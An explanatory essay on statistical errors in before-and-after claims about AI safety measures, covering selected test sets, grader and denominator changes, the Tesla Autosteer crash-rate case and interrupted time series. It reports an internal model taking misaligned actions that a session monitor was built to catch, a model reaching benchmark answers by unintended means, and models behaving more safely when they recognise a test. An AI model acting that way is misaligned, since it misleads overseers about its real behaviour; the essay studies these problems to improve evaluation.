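GPT-5.1 failed twice as often as the October model on the mental health test and about four times as often on the emotional reliance test, though OpenAI describes both regressions as slight. Early A/B tests, which give different users different models at the same time, suggested a small improvement over the October model for mental health and a regression for emotional reliance. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result. Even so, the hard test and the A/B tests gave opposite results for mental health, two weeks after the hard test had shown a fall of about 90% in failures.

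By April 2026 both categories no longer appeared in the table of hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports them on new "dynamic" tests, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI explains that models had reached the ceiling of some earlier tests. The new tests measure the share of all the model's messages that are safe, while the old ones judged only the last reply. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% in both categories, but because the tests and scoring changed, this result can't be compared directly with the 27% and 50% of August 2025 to measure progress.

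OpenAI ran the Thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on both the old and new tests, so the results can be checked against each other. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, mental health failures fell by 73% on the old test and 90% on the new one, and emotional reliance failures fell by 79% and 67%. Some of the old selection may carry over into the new simulations, but two quite different tests both show a large improvement between these models.

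In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported statistically insignificant regressions on the dynamic test for emotional reliance. Experiments with live users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the differences between its tests and the live results.

### Why developers use hard tests

OpenAI disclosed how it had selected the October cases, and it repeatedly says in its system cards that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. It also has a good reason for using them. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 5% of the replies to those messages fell short, an evaluator would have to read about 20 million messages to find a hundred bad replies. A test on which every model scores 99% also can't show progress. A collection of known failures is the right test for engineers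 who want to know whether a repair fixed the intended problem.

It is less clear whether such a test predicts what happens in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's hard-case tests, built from prompts that had led to misbehaviour before, with a method based on ordinary traffic. For the second method, they took a uniform sample of recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. They then examined 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the hard-case tests did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

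With only 13 cases, a method that is right three times in four could easily score 7. The researchers work for OpenAI and were testing their own method against the company's existing one. They also studied Thinking models, whereas the October update concerned an Instant model. For that update, the hard tests and the production estimate show a change in the same direction. The study gives more reason to doubt hard-case improvements reported without a production figure than to doubt this one.

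Outsiders can do little to check how the test cases were selected. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum gives hardly any detail about what the tests contain beyond the category names. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Simulations* that existing safety evaluations for mental health rely mainly on small simulated test sets whose relationship to the language of real users is unknown. Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, a vendor in this field.

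OpenAI has since been more explicit about how the choice of test cases affects a comparison. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that two older models refused fewer jailbreak attempts than the new one, and calls this "expected" because OpenAI had aimed the prompts at earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to produce training data for Astra. This guards against Astra doing well only because it had learned the test, but it doesn't remove the bias from using prompts built to defeat older models.

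### The July 2026 replay

The same difficulty arises when a developer tests a monitor by replaying past incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model took unwanted actions that existing tests hadn't captured. It then trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones.

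According to a footnote, the model won't necessarily repeat the same misaligned action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. How much this matters depends on which number the evaluator calculates. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI replayed 40 environments, the model misbehaved again in 16, and the monitor caught 14 of those 16.

- The rate of misbehaviour fell from 40 in 40 to 16 in 40, or by 60%. Selection distorts this figure, because every environment was in the set on account of an earlier failure. Some of the fall may come from the extra training, but without a control nobody can say how much.
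- The share that the monitor caught is 14 of 16, or 88%. The 24 quiet replays don't enter into it, so the model's better luck can't inflate it.

Combining the two would misleadingly show a 95% fall in uncaught misbehaviour, from 40 cases to 2. Most of that drop comes from the 24 replays in which the monitor had nothing to catch. OpenAI's claim is about what the safeguards caught, so it is closer to the sounder figure. But the company published no counts, and "considerably more" needs a comparison with the old safeguards. If OpenAI collected incidents that the old safeguards had missed, then by definition those safeguards caught none of them, and some improvement is almost guaranteed. A fair comparison would run the old and new monitors over the same 16 new transcripts.

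The share caught also depends on which incidents are in the set. To test an earlier monitor, OpenAI used fixed transcripts from real internal sessions, which avoids the problem in the footnote because the model doesn't have to misbehave again. The monitor gave a severity rating of at least 3 out of 4 to 97.6% of 21 transcripts that staff had labelled as severe, but to only 69% of 63 borderline transcripts. When OpenAI removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type that nobody had foreseen, fewer than half of the severe cases were rated 3 or higher. A set of past incidents contains only those that somebody noticed, so it probably resembles the 21 severe transcripts more than it resembles future incidents.

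### Fresh cases and an unchanged control

The simplest remedy is to test on cases that nobody picked for their results. An evaluator can draw a random sample of tasks and run both systems on it. For rare problems, the evaluator can first select conversations by what the user wrote, such as messages that show signs of a delusion, and then sample at random within that group. This gives the evaluator enough relevant conversations without favoring those where the old model failed. A developer that also wants a hard test can publish the two results together. OpenAI, for example, reports GPT-5.5 Instant's factual errors both on conversations that users had flagged as wrong and on its main set, which consists of prompts representative of fact-heavy traffic.

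If the evaluator has only the selected cases, the old system has to be rerun on them at the same time as the new one is tested. The original failures are then used only to choose the cases, and the rerun provides the baseline. In the mixed example, the old system fails on 16 of the 49 cases in the rerun. A fix that halves every failure probability gives 8 failures. Comparing 8 with 16 gives the true reduction of 50%, whereas comparing 8 with the original 49 gave 84%. Chance could easily produce a gap between numbers this small, so the evaluator should run each case many times. Ten runs per case would give about 160 failures for the old system and 80 for the new one.

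Williams and colleagues similarly used an unchanged model to check their replay method. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment again and compared the results with its original behaviour. Any difference had to come from the replay, since the model and the conversations were the same. Such differences caused most of their largest prediction errors, including the worst, a predicted misbehaviour rate 21 times lower than the real one. An evaluator who compares replays of a new model with production records of an old one could mistake such a gap for an improvement.

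Rerunning the old system removes the effect of luck and of a changed test environment, but only fresh cases can reveal failures that have moved elsewhere. Fresh cases can still miss rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Developers still need hard tests for behaviour that is rarer and more dangerous.

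### Correcting counts that nobody can rerun

Sometimes there is no way to run the old system again, because the "before" figure is a count of real incidents. Road engineers have the same problem when they rebuild a junction after a year with many crashes. Ezra Hauer, a Canadian road-safety researcher, developed the use of the empirical Bayes method for such cases. It combines the junction's own record with the average of similar junctions:

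expected count without the measure = w × group mean + (1 − w) × own count

w = group mean ÷ (group mean + variance of the true rates)

The variance of the true rates measures how much the members of the group really differ. An evaluator can estimate it by subtracting the mean of the recorded counts from their variance, because the mean is roughly the part of the variance that comes from chance. When the members hardly differ, w is close to 1 and the method treats an extreme count as mostly luck. As the differences grow, w falls toward 0 and the method leaves the count closer to its recorded value.

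Suppose a company uses an AI agent in 200 similar workflows. The workflows average 4 harmful actions each per month, and the counts have a variance of 12. The variance of the true rates is then 12 − 4 = 8, and w is 4 ÷ (4 + 8) = 1/3. One workflow has 16 harmful actions in a month, so the company adds a monitor there, and the next month the workflow has 9. The naive estimate of the reduction is 44%. But the expected count without the monitor is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 16 = 12, and the fall from 12 to 9 is only 25%. Under the usual assumptions of the method, the count in a month without the monitor would vary around 12 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the evaluator can't rule out that the monitor had no effect.

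The estimated reduction depends heavily on the comparison workflows. If their counts had a variance of 8, the expected count would be 10 and the reduction 10%. With a variance of 20, the expected count would be 13.6 and the reduction 34%. An evaluator who chooses which workflows are "similar" after seeing the results can therefore pick a flattering group as easily as a flattering month. Road engineers usually estimate the group mean from traffic volume and road type, which leaves less room for choice. For AI agents, the mean could be estimated from the number of sessions and the type of task.

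The correction, like dropping a bad month from the baseline, understates the effect of a repair if the extreme count had a lasting cause, such as a faulty tool. It also requires the developer to run at least some tasks more than once, because a single pass or fail on each of 1,000 tasks doesn't show whether all the tasks carry a 5% risk or a few carry a much larger one. The false fall is 95% in the first case and 67% in the second.

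## Measuring before and after with the same instrument

The corrections so far assume that a developer counts harm the same way before and after the intervention. If the counting changes, the reported rate can fall even though users encounter just as much harm. The numerator changes if a grader or monitor starts to treat different things as harmful, and the denominator changes if records of the underlying traffic go missing. A claim about Tesla's cars is an unusually well-documented example of a missing denominator, because a lawsuit forced the release of the data.

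### Tesla's Autosteer

In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when his car drove under a tractor-trailer with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance package, switched on. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In its closing report, it also compared crash rates before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, Autopilot's automatic steering component. Electrek reported that NHTSA counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed, found a fall from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, and concluded that the rate had dropped "by almost 40 percent". According to Claims Journal, Tesla cited the finding in public statements, including one after a fatal Autopilot crash in California.

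NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or miles. Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, requested both in February 2017, sued in June and received the data in November 2018. NHTSA had argued that releasing them would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation. There were 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million, and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it, or 0.81. The rate fell by 39%, so NHTSA's arithmetic was correct.

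The mistake was in how NHTSA counted mileage. It had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla supplied the last odometer reading before the installation and the next one after it. For most cars, at least one reading was missing or the two were far apart. NHTSA left out the miles it couldn't assign to either period but still counted the crashes.

| What the records contain | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
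|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Other incomplete records | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The negative mileage comes from eleven cars for which NHTSA subtracted a reading from zero, and it hardly matters. The 14,260 cars with only a later reading matter much more, because NHTSA counted their 15 crashes before Autosteer but none of the miles they drove in that period. NHTSA reported that about a third of the cars had been driven before the installation. The records show that 28,904 had, or two-thirds, and NHTSA counted earlier miles for only half of them.

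The 8,881 cars with a gap have about 59 million unassigned miles, 2.6 times the earlier miles that NHTSA counted for them. Leaving miles out raises both crash rates, but it raises the earlier one far more because its denominator is smaller, so Autosteer would have looked even safer if Tesla had lost more of its installation records.

The estimate changes sign as the two periods become more comparable:

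| Cars and miles included | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cars, as NHTSA counted them | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |
| Only cars with an exact mileage or two readings | 1.05 | 0.94 | −11% |
| The same cars, with half of the gap added to each period | 0.72 | 0.75 | +4% |
| Only cars with an exact mileage | 0.76 | 1.21 | +59% |

Splitting the gap equally is only an assumption, since nobody outside Tesla knows when in the gap each car received Autosteer. But this assumption alone is enough to make the fall disappear.

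### How far to trust the 59% rise

Quality Control Systems writes that it can't judge whether the data are trustworthy, and it doesn't claim that Autosteer made cars 59% more dangerous. In its statistical model of the 5,714 cars, the odds of a crash are about 2.4 times higher after installation. But in the same model, cars crash less the further they drive, so either the mileage is wrong or crashed cars drove less because they were being repaired. The raw counts, 32 crashes before and 64 after, give a smaller rise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to about 143%.

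Survivorship may explain much of the difference between the earlier and later crash rates. A car entered the data only if it lasted long enough to get Autosteer, so a crash that destroyed a car before then is missing from the "before" count, while a crash that destroyed a car afterwards is included. Missing wrecks would also explain why 83 of the 86 cars that crashed before the installation went on to drive after it, which Quality Control Systems finds remarkable. Nineteen missing wrecks would be enough to raise the earlier rate in the 5,714 cars to the later one.

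It is also unclear how Tesla learned of every crash, particularly high-speed ones in rural areas, where a wrecked car may not transmit any data. Other flaws would make Autosteer look more effective. Tesla switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the miles driven before Autosteer also lacked those features. NHTSA had also requested data only on cars with Autopilot, so it had no similar Teslas without Autopilot for comparison.

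So the 59% rise isn't a good estimate of Autosteer's effect either, though it is enough to discredit the 40% fall. A Highway Loss Data Institute study of insurance records, cited by Quality Control Systems, suggests a smaller effect. It found 13% fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled and no significant effect on injury or property-damage claims.

In May 2018 NHTSA called its own comparison "cursory" and said it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness. Tesla responded to the critique by saying that the data covered about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by 2019. That is a reason to want newer data, but it doesn't correct a figure Tesla had been citing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies autonomous vehicles, was milder in Claims Journal, suggesting that an overworked agency had made a rough calculation that probably took on more significance than anyone intended.

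### Denominators in AI logs

An AI developer can make the same mistake if it keeps reports of harmful replies for years but deletes conversation logs after three months. If it divides six months of earlier reports by the three months of conversations it still has, the calculated earlier rate is double the true one, and a measure with no effect appears to halve the harm. An evaluator should check that every event in the numerator comes from traffic that the denominator includes.

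Even with complete logs, rates from before and after a measure can't be compared directly if the unit changes. If every conversation has ten replies and 5% of conversations contain one harmful reply, the rate is 5% per conversation but 0.5% per reply. OpenAI made this kind of change when it switched from grading only the last reply to grading every message.

The number of attempts also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, a tester who tries it 392 times will get at least one such reply 98% of the time. They found a published comparison of two methods of attacking a model, with success rates of 31% and 89%, in which one method was scored on a single attempt per request and the other on the best of 392.

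### Graders and definitions

OpenAI grades its standard safety tests with language models, and switching graders can be enough to change the score. In an extreme case from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a keyword check counted 96.0% of one group of attacks as successful, while a grader model counted 2.7%.

A grader can miss harmful replies and can flag harmless ones by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues combine the two errors in one formula:

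measured rate = share of harmful replies caught × true rate + share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful replies half the time, and a grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. The grader reports a harmful-reply rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Even an unchanged grader can therefore favour a new model if retraining has altered how the model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

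When harm is rare, false alarms can make up much of the count. Suppose that 40 replies in 10,000 are truly harmful and that the grader catches 80% of them, or 32. If it also flags 0.2% of the harmless replies, that adds about 20, for a total of 52. A better grader with the same catch rate flags only 0.05% of harmless replies, which adds about 5, for a total of 37. Reported harm falls by 29% even though the model hasn't changed.

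An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate. But a false-alarm rate this low is hard to estimate precisely. To estimate a rate of 0.2% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 32,000 harmless replies. Checking only the flagged replies by hand takes much less work. In the example, people would read 52 replies flagged by the first grader and 37 flagged by the second, and would confirm 32 cases in each set. To find out whether the share of missed cases changed, the evaluator also needs a sample of replies that neither grader flagged.

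A developer can also change what counts as harmful. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Previously, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could help people create or obtain and deploy them. Under the 2026 card for Opus 4.8, a model has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, while the post calls it a higher threshold. Judging by the quoted wording, the post is right, because a model could give real help without replacing a specialist. Opus 4.8 could therefore stay below the new threshold even if it would have crossed the old one.

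Developers have to update their test questions from time to time. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that it updated its tracking and surveillance tests to keep up with new threats. Scores on the updated tests can be compared only with those of older models that took the same version.

### Monitors that find more

A better monitor can make a safer system look more dangerous. Suppose an AI agent takes 100 harmful actions a month and the old monitor detects 30. A new monitor detects 80% of harmful actions and interrupts the agent early, which reduces their number to 50 a month. The company now records 40 incidents a month, a third more than before, although the agent takes half as many harmful actions. If outsiders judge the company by its incident count, it has a reason to monitor less thoroughly.

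Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains a small real example from BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web and so measures capability rather than safety. In March 2026, after the card was published, Anthropic used a better method to detect cheating and found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. The number of known cheats rose even though the model had not changed. Anthropic marked the nine as incorrect, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

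Anthropic did this without rerunning the test, which is quick but assumes that the model would have failed all nine questions if it hadn't cheated. The company also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. Scores for the others still depend on the old detector, so anyone comparing them with the corrected score compares results from two different instruments.

When the monitor is itself the safety measure, the old records contain no count made with it. The developer can create one by running the monitor on stored sessions from before the launch, or by running it on live sessions for a few weeks before letting it block anything.

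### Models that recognise a test

Even if the test, the grader and the counting rules stay the same, they can measure something different when the new model is better at noticing that it is being tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes frontier models as increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose two versions of a model both give harmful replies 10% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 2% of the time when they do. The old version recognises 40% of the test cases, so its measured rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. The new version recognises 70%, so its measured rate is 4.4%. The measured rate falls by 35%, but real users still get harmful replies 10% of the time because there is no test to recognise.

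The tests of Opus 4.8 described in the LessWrong post give some support to both parts of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked the model to tell evaluations from real deployment data. Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time, against 68% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. These figures measure accuracy when the model was asked, not how often it noticed a test unprompted. It remarked on being tested in 26.3% of cases on a sabotage test, up from 21.7%, but such remarks fell from 3.4% to 1.2% on another test.

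To see whether recognising a test changed Opus 4.8's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, a kind of experiment also reported in its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The model then became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, and it deceived and left out important information more often. Anthropic considers the effect modest. Part of it may come from disturbing the model at all, because suppressing one meaningless signal reduced the model's remarks about testing roughly as much as suppressing the real ones. An evaluator therefore can't use the experiment to work out how many points to subtract from a safety score, but would find it hard to justify subtracting none.

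Regrading stored replies can't fix this, because the model replies differently when it recognises a test. The evaluator needs cases that look less like tests. Replayed conversations like those Williams and colleagues used should help, though perhaps only partly. Opus 4.8 rated transcripts based on real sessions as more realistic than simulated ones but less realistic than genuine sessions. The safest check is the rate in production. If a test shows a 35% fall and the production rate hasn't moved, test recognition is one of the first explanations to consider.

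### Re-baselining as a correction

When the instrument has changed, a developer should re-baseline, that is, recompute the "before" figure so that it matches the "after" figure:

1. Keep the old model, and store its replies together with the prompts, the settings and the grader's verdict on each reply. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that without such detailed logs it is often impossible to correct a comparison later.
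2. Grade the old replies with the new grader, and the new replies with the old one. If the test questions have changed, the old model has to answer the new questions, as OpenAI's August 2025 model did for the retrospective mental-health tests.
3. Rebuild the denominator by applying one rule about which traffic counts to both periods.
4. Publish both series for a period in which both instruments were in use.

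Suppose the developer in the grader example launched a safety measure in the same week as the better grader. Grading both sets of replies both ways gives these rates per 10,000:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's replies | 52 | 37 |
| New model's replies | 45 | 30 |

A developer that compares its last published figure with its latest one will report a fall from 52 to 30, or 42%. In this example, the true rate fell from 40 to about 31, or 22%. Using the old grader for both measurements gives a fall of 13%, and using the new grader for both gives 19%. The new grader comes closer to the true fall because it adds fewer false alarms to both figures, and a constant number of false alarms makes the percentage fall look smaller.

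Often the developer can't regrade the whole history and wants to convert the older figures instead. The right conversion depends on how the graders differ. Here the new grader gives 37 where the old one gave 52, and they differ only in their false alarms, so subtracting 15 from each older figure is correct. For example, if the true rate in January was 60, the old grader would have reported 68 and the new one 53. Subtracting 15 from 68 gives 53, whereas multiplying by 37/52 gives 48. If the graders differed instead in how many harmful replies they caught, multiplying would be better. One month of overlap can't show which correction applies, so the developer should regrade at least two months with very different rates.

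The old model also has to stay the same, but developers can update a model without changing its product name. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that its comparison figures for models still in service come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. If a company has improved the old model since launch, the new model's gain will look smaller than it would against the launch version. Either comparison can be useful, as long as the developer names the exact version.

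Re-baselining can also let the developer pick the grader that gives more flattering results, so the developer should publish all four numbers. A simpler precaution is to change the grader in a month when no safety measure launches, which makes any jump that month much easier to attribute to the grader.

### A baseline that moves with each release

A developer can also change its baseline without correcting anything, by comparing each new model only with the one before it. Suppose each release raises the risk of some harm by 10% and the developer accepts any increase below 15%. Ten releases in a row will pass, and the risk will have grown by a factor of 2.6. If the developer had instead compared each release with the original model and set a limit of 50%, the fifth release would have failed.

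OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores show how much the choice of baseline can matter when evaluating a safety measure. If the test didn't change between the November and December system cards, GPT-5.2 had 80% fewer failures than the August 2025 model, slightly more failures than its immediate predecessor, and over four times as many failures as the October model.

Companies face the same choice when they assess the danger of releasing a model. They often estimate its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems (for instance, one with only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of companies' safety policies found that they are inconsistent in specifying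 which baseline they use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is also often unclear whether the existing systems in the baseline include the company's own or only those of its competitors.

The case for a post-AI baseline is that it matches the decision the company faces. If people can already get the same dangerous help easily from another model, one more release adds little risk, and blaming the new model for all of the harm would ignore what would have happened without it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Risk relative to this baseline is also easier to measure. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that catastrophes are too rare to estimate their absolute probability well, but testers can compare two models.

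A pre-AI baseline takes more guesswork. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a harm would occur without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, and then adds the effect of the models. This works for harms like cyberattacks, which people carried out long before they had AI, but less well for an AI system escaping human control, which has no earlier rate. Estimating the baseline will probably get harder as fewer people work without AI and can serve as a comparison.

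The argument for accepting that difficulty is that a post-AI baseline lets total risk grow unnoticed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the frog in slowly heated water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that comparing a new model with existing ones can be valuable, but warns that using them as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Competition makes this more likely. One company releases a slightly more dangerous model, a rival uses it to justify its own, and the first company then cites the rival's. Both companies can be correct that each release added little risk. According to GovAI, some companies' safety frameworks already allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

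A post-AI baseline is suitable for estimating what one release adds, but a limit on total risk needs a fixed baseline. This doesn't always require reconstructing the pre-AI world. A company could keep a 2023 model and a fixed set of tests, and publish how each new model compares with the 2023 model on those tests, alongside the comparison with its predecessor.

Without such a fixed point, even a careful company can end up relying on a chain of comparisons. Anthropic carried over the risk profile of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to Opus 4.8 instead of doing a new risk assessment, reasoning that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than the earlier model. According to the LessWrong post, Opus 4.8 outperformed Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic discounted those results. The wording of the weapons threshold had also changed in the meantime. For the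 comparison to hold, Anthropic would need to assess both models against both wordings.

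## Separating the effect from a trend already under way

A fixed test set and an unchanged grader still don't show what would have happened without the safety measure. In the invented series, the rate of harmful responses was already falling by 3 per 10,000 a month when the developer launched its measure in July. An interrupted time series analysis extends that trend past the launch and uses it as the counterfactual.

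| | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected from January to June | 42 | 39 | 36 | 33 | 30 | 27 | 34.5 |
| Recorded | 40 | 37 | 34 | 31 | 28 | 25 | 32.5 |
| Difference | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The mean fell by 20 points between the two halves of the year. The existing decline accounts for 18 of those points and the measure for 2. Compared with a projection of that decline, the measure cut harmful responses by 6%, whereas the developer announced a cut of 38%.

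### The regression equation

Evaluators usually make the projection with segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the months before the launch and another to the months after it:

Y = β0 + β1 × T + β2 × X + β3 × (T − L) × X + ε

Y is the rate in a given month, and T is the month's number, from 1 for January to 12 for December. X is 0 before the launch and 1 from the launch onwards. L is the number of the first month with the measure, here 7. The regression estimates four coefficients:

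- β0 is the starting level, the height of the earlier line at month 0. In the invented series it is 63.
- β1 is the earlier slope, the monthly change before the launch. Here it is −3.
- β2 is the change in level, the gap in the launch month between the later line and the extended earlier one. Here it is −2.
- β3 is the change in slope. Here it is 0, because the rate kept falling by 3 a month.

The last term, ε, is the random difference between a month's value and the line. It is zero in every month of the invented series, which never happens with real data. The slope after the launch is β1 + β3, and the estimated effect in any later month is β2 + β3 × (T − L).

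Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, write the last interaction as T × X, without subtracting L. This doesn't change the two fitted lines, but β2 then measures the gap between them at month 0 instead of at the launch. Suppose the rate drops by 2 at a July launch and then falls by 4 a month instead of 3. β2 is −2 with L in the equation and +5 without it, so a reader who took +5 for the change at launch would think the measure had raised the harm rate. *Evaluation of a quality improvement intervention for obstetric and neonatal care*, a study of public health facilities in six Indian states, avoids this problem by counting months since the intervention.

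Level and slope can also change in opposite directions. Suppose a new monitor cuts the rate by 6 at once, but staff then neglect other fixes because the monitor seems to be working, so the rate falls by only 1 a month instead of 3. β2 is −6 and β3 is +2. The estimated effect is −6 in July, zero in October and +4 in December, with an average of −1 over the six months. A company that published only the July estimate would overstate the monitor's benefit over that period.

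The same arithmetic can turn an apparent gain into a loss, as Wilder and Zhou illustrate. If each later month in the invented series had been 4 higher, the second-half mean would be 36.5. The simple comparison would still show a 30% fall from 52.5. But the projection is 34.5, so the measure would have added 2 harmful responses per 10,000.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They had 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with between 600 and 1,100 admissions a month. Earlier research suggested that the acute danger from passive smoking disappears quickly, so they modelled a sudden drop in level with no change in slope. Admissions were 11% below the projection. Few AI developers have five years of consistent monthly counts, and a shorter history makes the projection much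 less certain.

### How much history a projection needs

Suppose each month's rate varies randomly around the trend with a standard deviation σ of 4, as in the earlier example of searching for a baseline. With n months before the launch and m months after it, the standard error of the average effect, which is the typical size of its random error, is:

standard error = σ × √(1/m + 1/n + 3(n + m)² ÷ (n(n² − 1)))

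The table gives the result for six months of follow-up.

| Months before the launch | Standard error of the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 2.5 |
| 36 | 2.2 |

An effect has to be about twice its standard error before an evaluator can distinguish it from chance. With six earlier months, that means a drop of about 12 points, so the projection couldn't confirm a 2-point effect or rule out a 10-point one. The simple comparison of two half-year means looks more precise, with a standard error of only 2.3 points, because the evaluator has assumed there is no trend. Here, that assumption makes the estimate wrong by 18 points.

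Even an endless history would leave a standard error of 1.6, because the six later months vary too. Splitting months into weeks doesn't help much, since each weekly figure covers fewer conversations and is noisier. Lopez Bernal and colleagues give no minimum number of points, and they warn that a longer history can make the projection worse if the trend changed during it. For a chatbot, three years of records may cover several models and a very different group of users.

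The formula also assumes that each month's random error is independent of the previous month's, which is often false. A jailbreak that spreads in May will probably still be circulating in June, so both months will lie above the fitted line. This correlation between neighbouring months is called autocorrelation. In a long series where it is 0.5, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the calculated one, and a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one about 26% of the time. Evaluators can check for autocorrelation by plotting each month's distance from the line, and can use regression methods that allow for it.

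Counts of harmful replies may also vary more than the standard formulas for counts allow, because one user with a working jailbreak can produce dozens in an afternoon. In the Italian example, adjusting for extra variation widened the 95% confidence interval for the reduction from 7.5%–13.6% to 4.7%–16.1%.

The invented series also covers only one calendar year, so an evaluator could not tell a lasting decline from a seasonal one, in which the rate falls every autumn and jumps back every January. An evaluator needs at least two years of earlier data, so that each calendar month appears at least twice. The regression can then include a term for each month or a smooth yearly wave. Adjusting for the seasons barely changed the Italian result, but that study had three Januaries before the ban. A developer whose product is popular with students would have to account for students' summer holidays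 with much less data.

A gradual rollout has no single launch date. Suppose a measure cuts the rate by 8 wherever it is active, and the developer applies it to 25% of traffic in July, 50% in August, 75% in September and all traffic from October. If X jumps from 0 to 1 in July, the average estimated effect is −6, because the measure reached only three-quarters of the half-year's traffic. Setting X to the share of traffic with the measure (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and then 1) recovers the −8. This works only if the first users to get the measure resemble the rest, which is doubtful if the developer started with volunteers or low-risk accounts.

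### When a straight line cannot continue

The trend line in the invented series reaches zero in September of the following year. By December it predicts an impossible rate of −9 harmful responses per 10,000, so a developer with an actual rate of 1 that month would appear to have increased the rate by 10 per 10,000.

The usual remedy is to fit the line to the logarithm of the rate, so that the rate falls by a constant percentage and never reaches zero. *The impact of assisted reproductive technology treatment coverage* uses this method for marriages, pregnancies and births, and converts the coefficients back into ratios. When the line is fitted to January to June of the invented series, the rate falls by 5.6% a month and the projected average for the second half of the year is 37.2. The estimated effect is then −4.7 instead of −2.

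| Assumed course without the measure | Projected mean | Estimated effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the January–June average | 52.5 | −20 | 38% |
| Stays at the June level | 45 | −12.5 | 28% |
| Falls by 5.6% a month | 37.2 | −4.7 | 13% |
| Falls by 3 a month | 34.5 | −2 | 6% |

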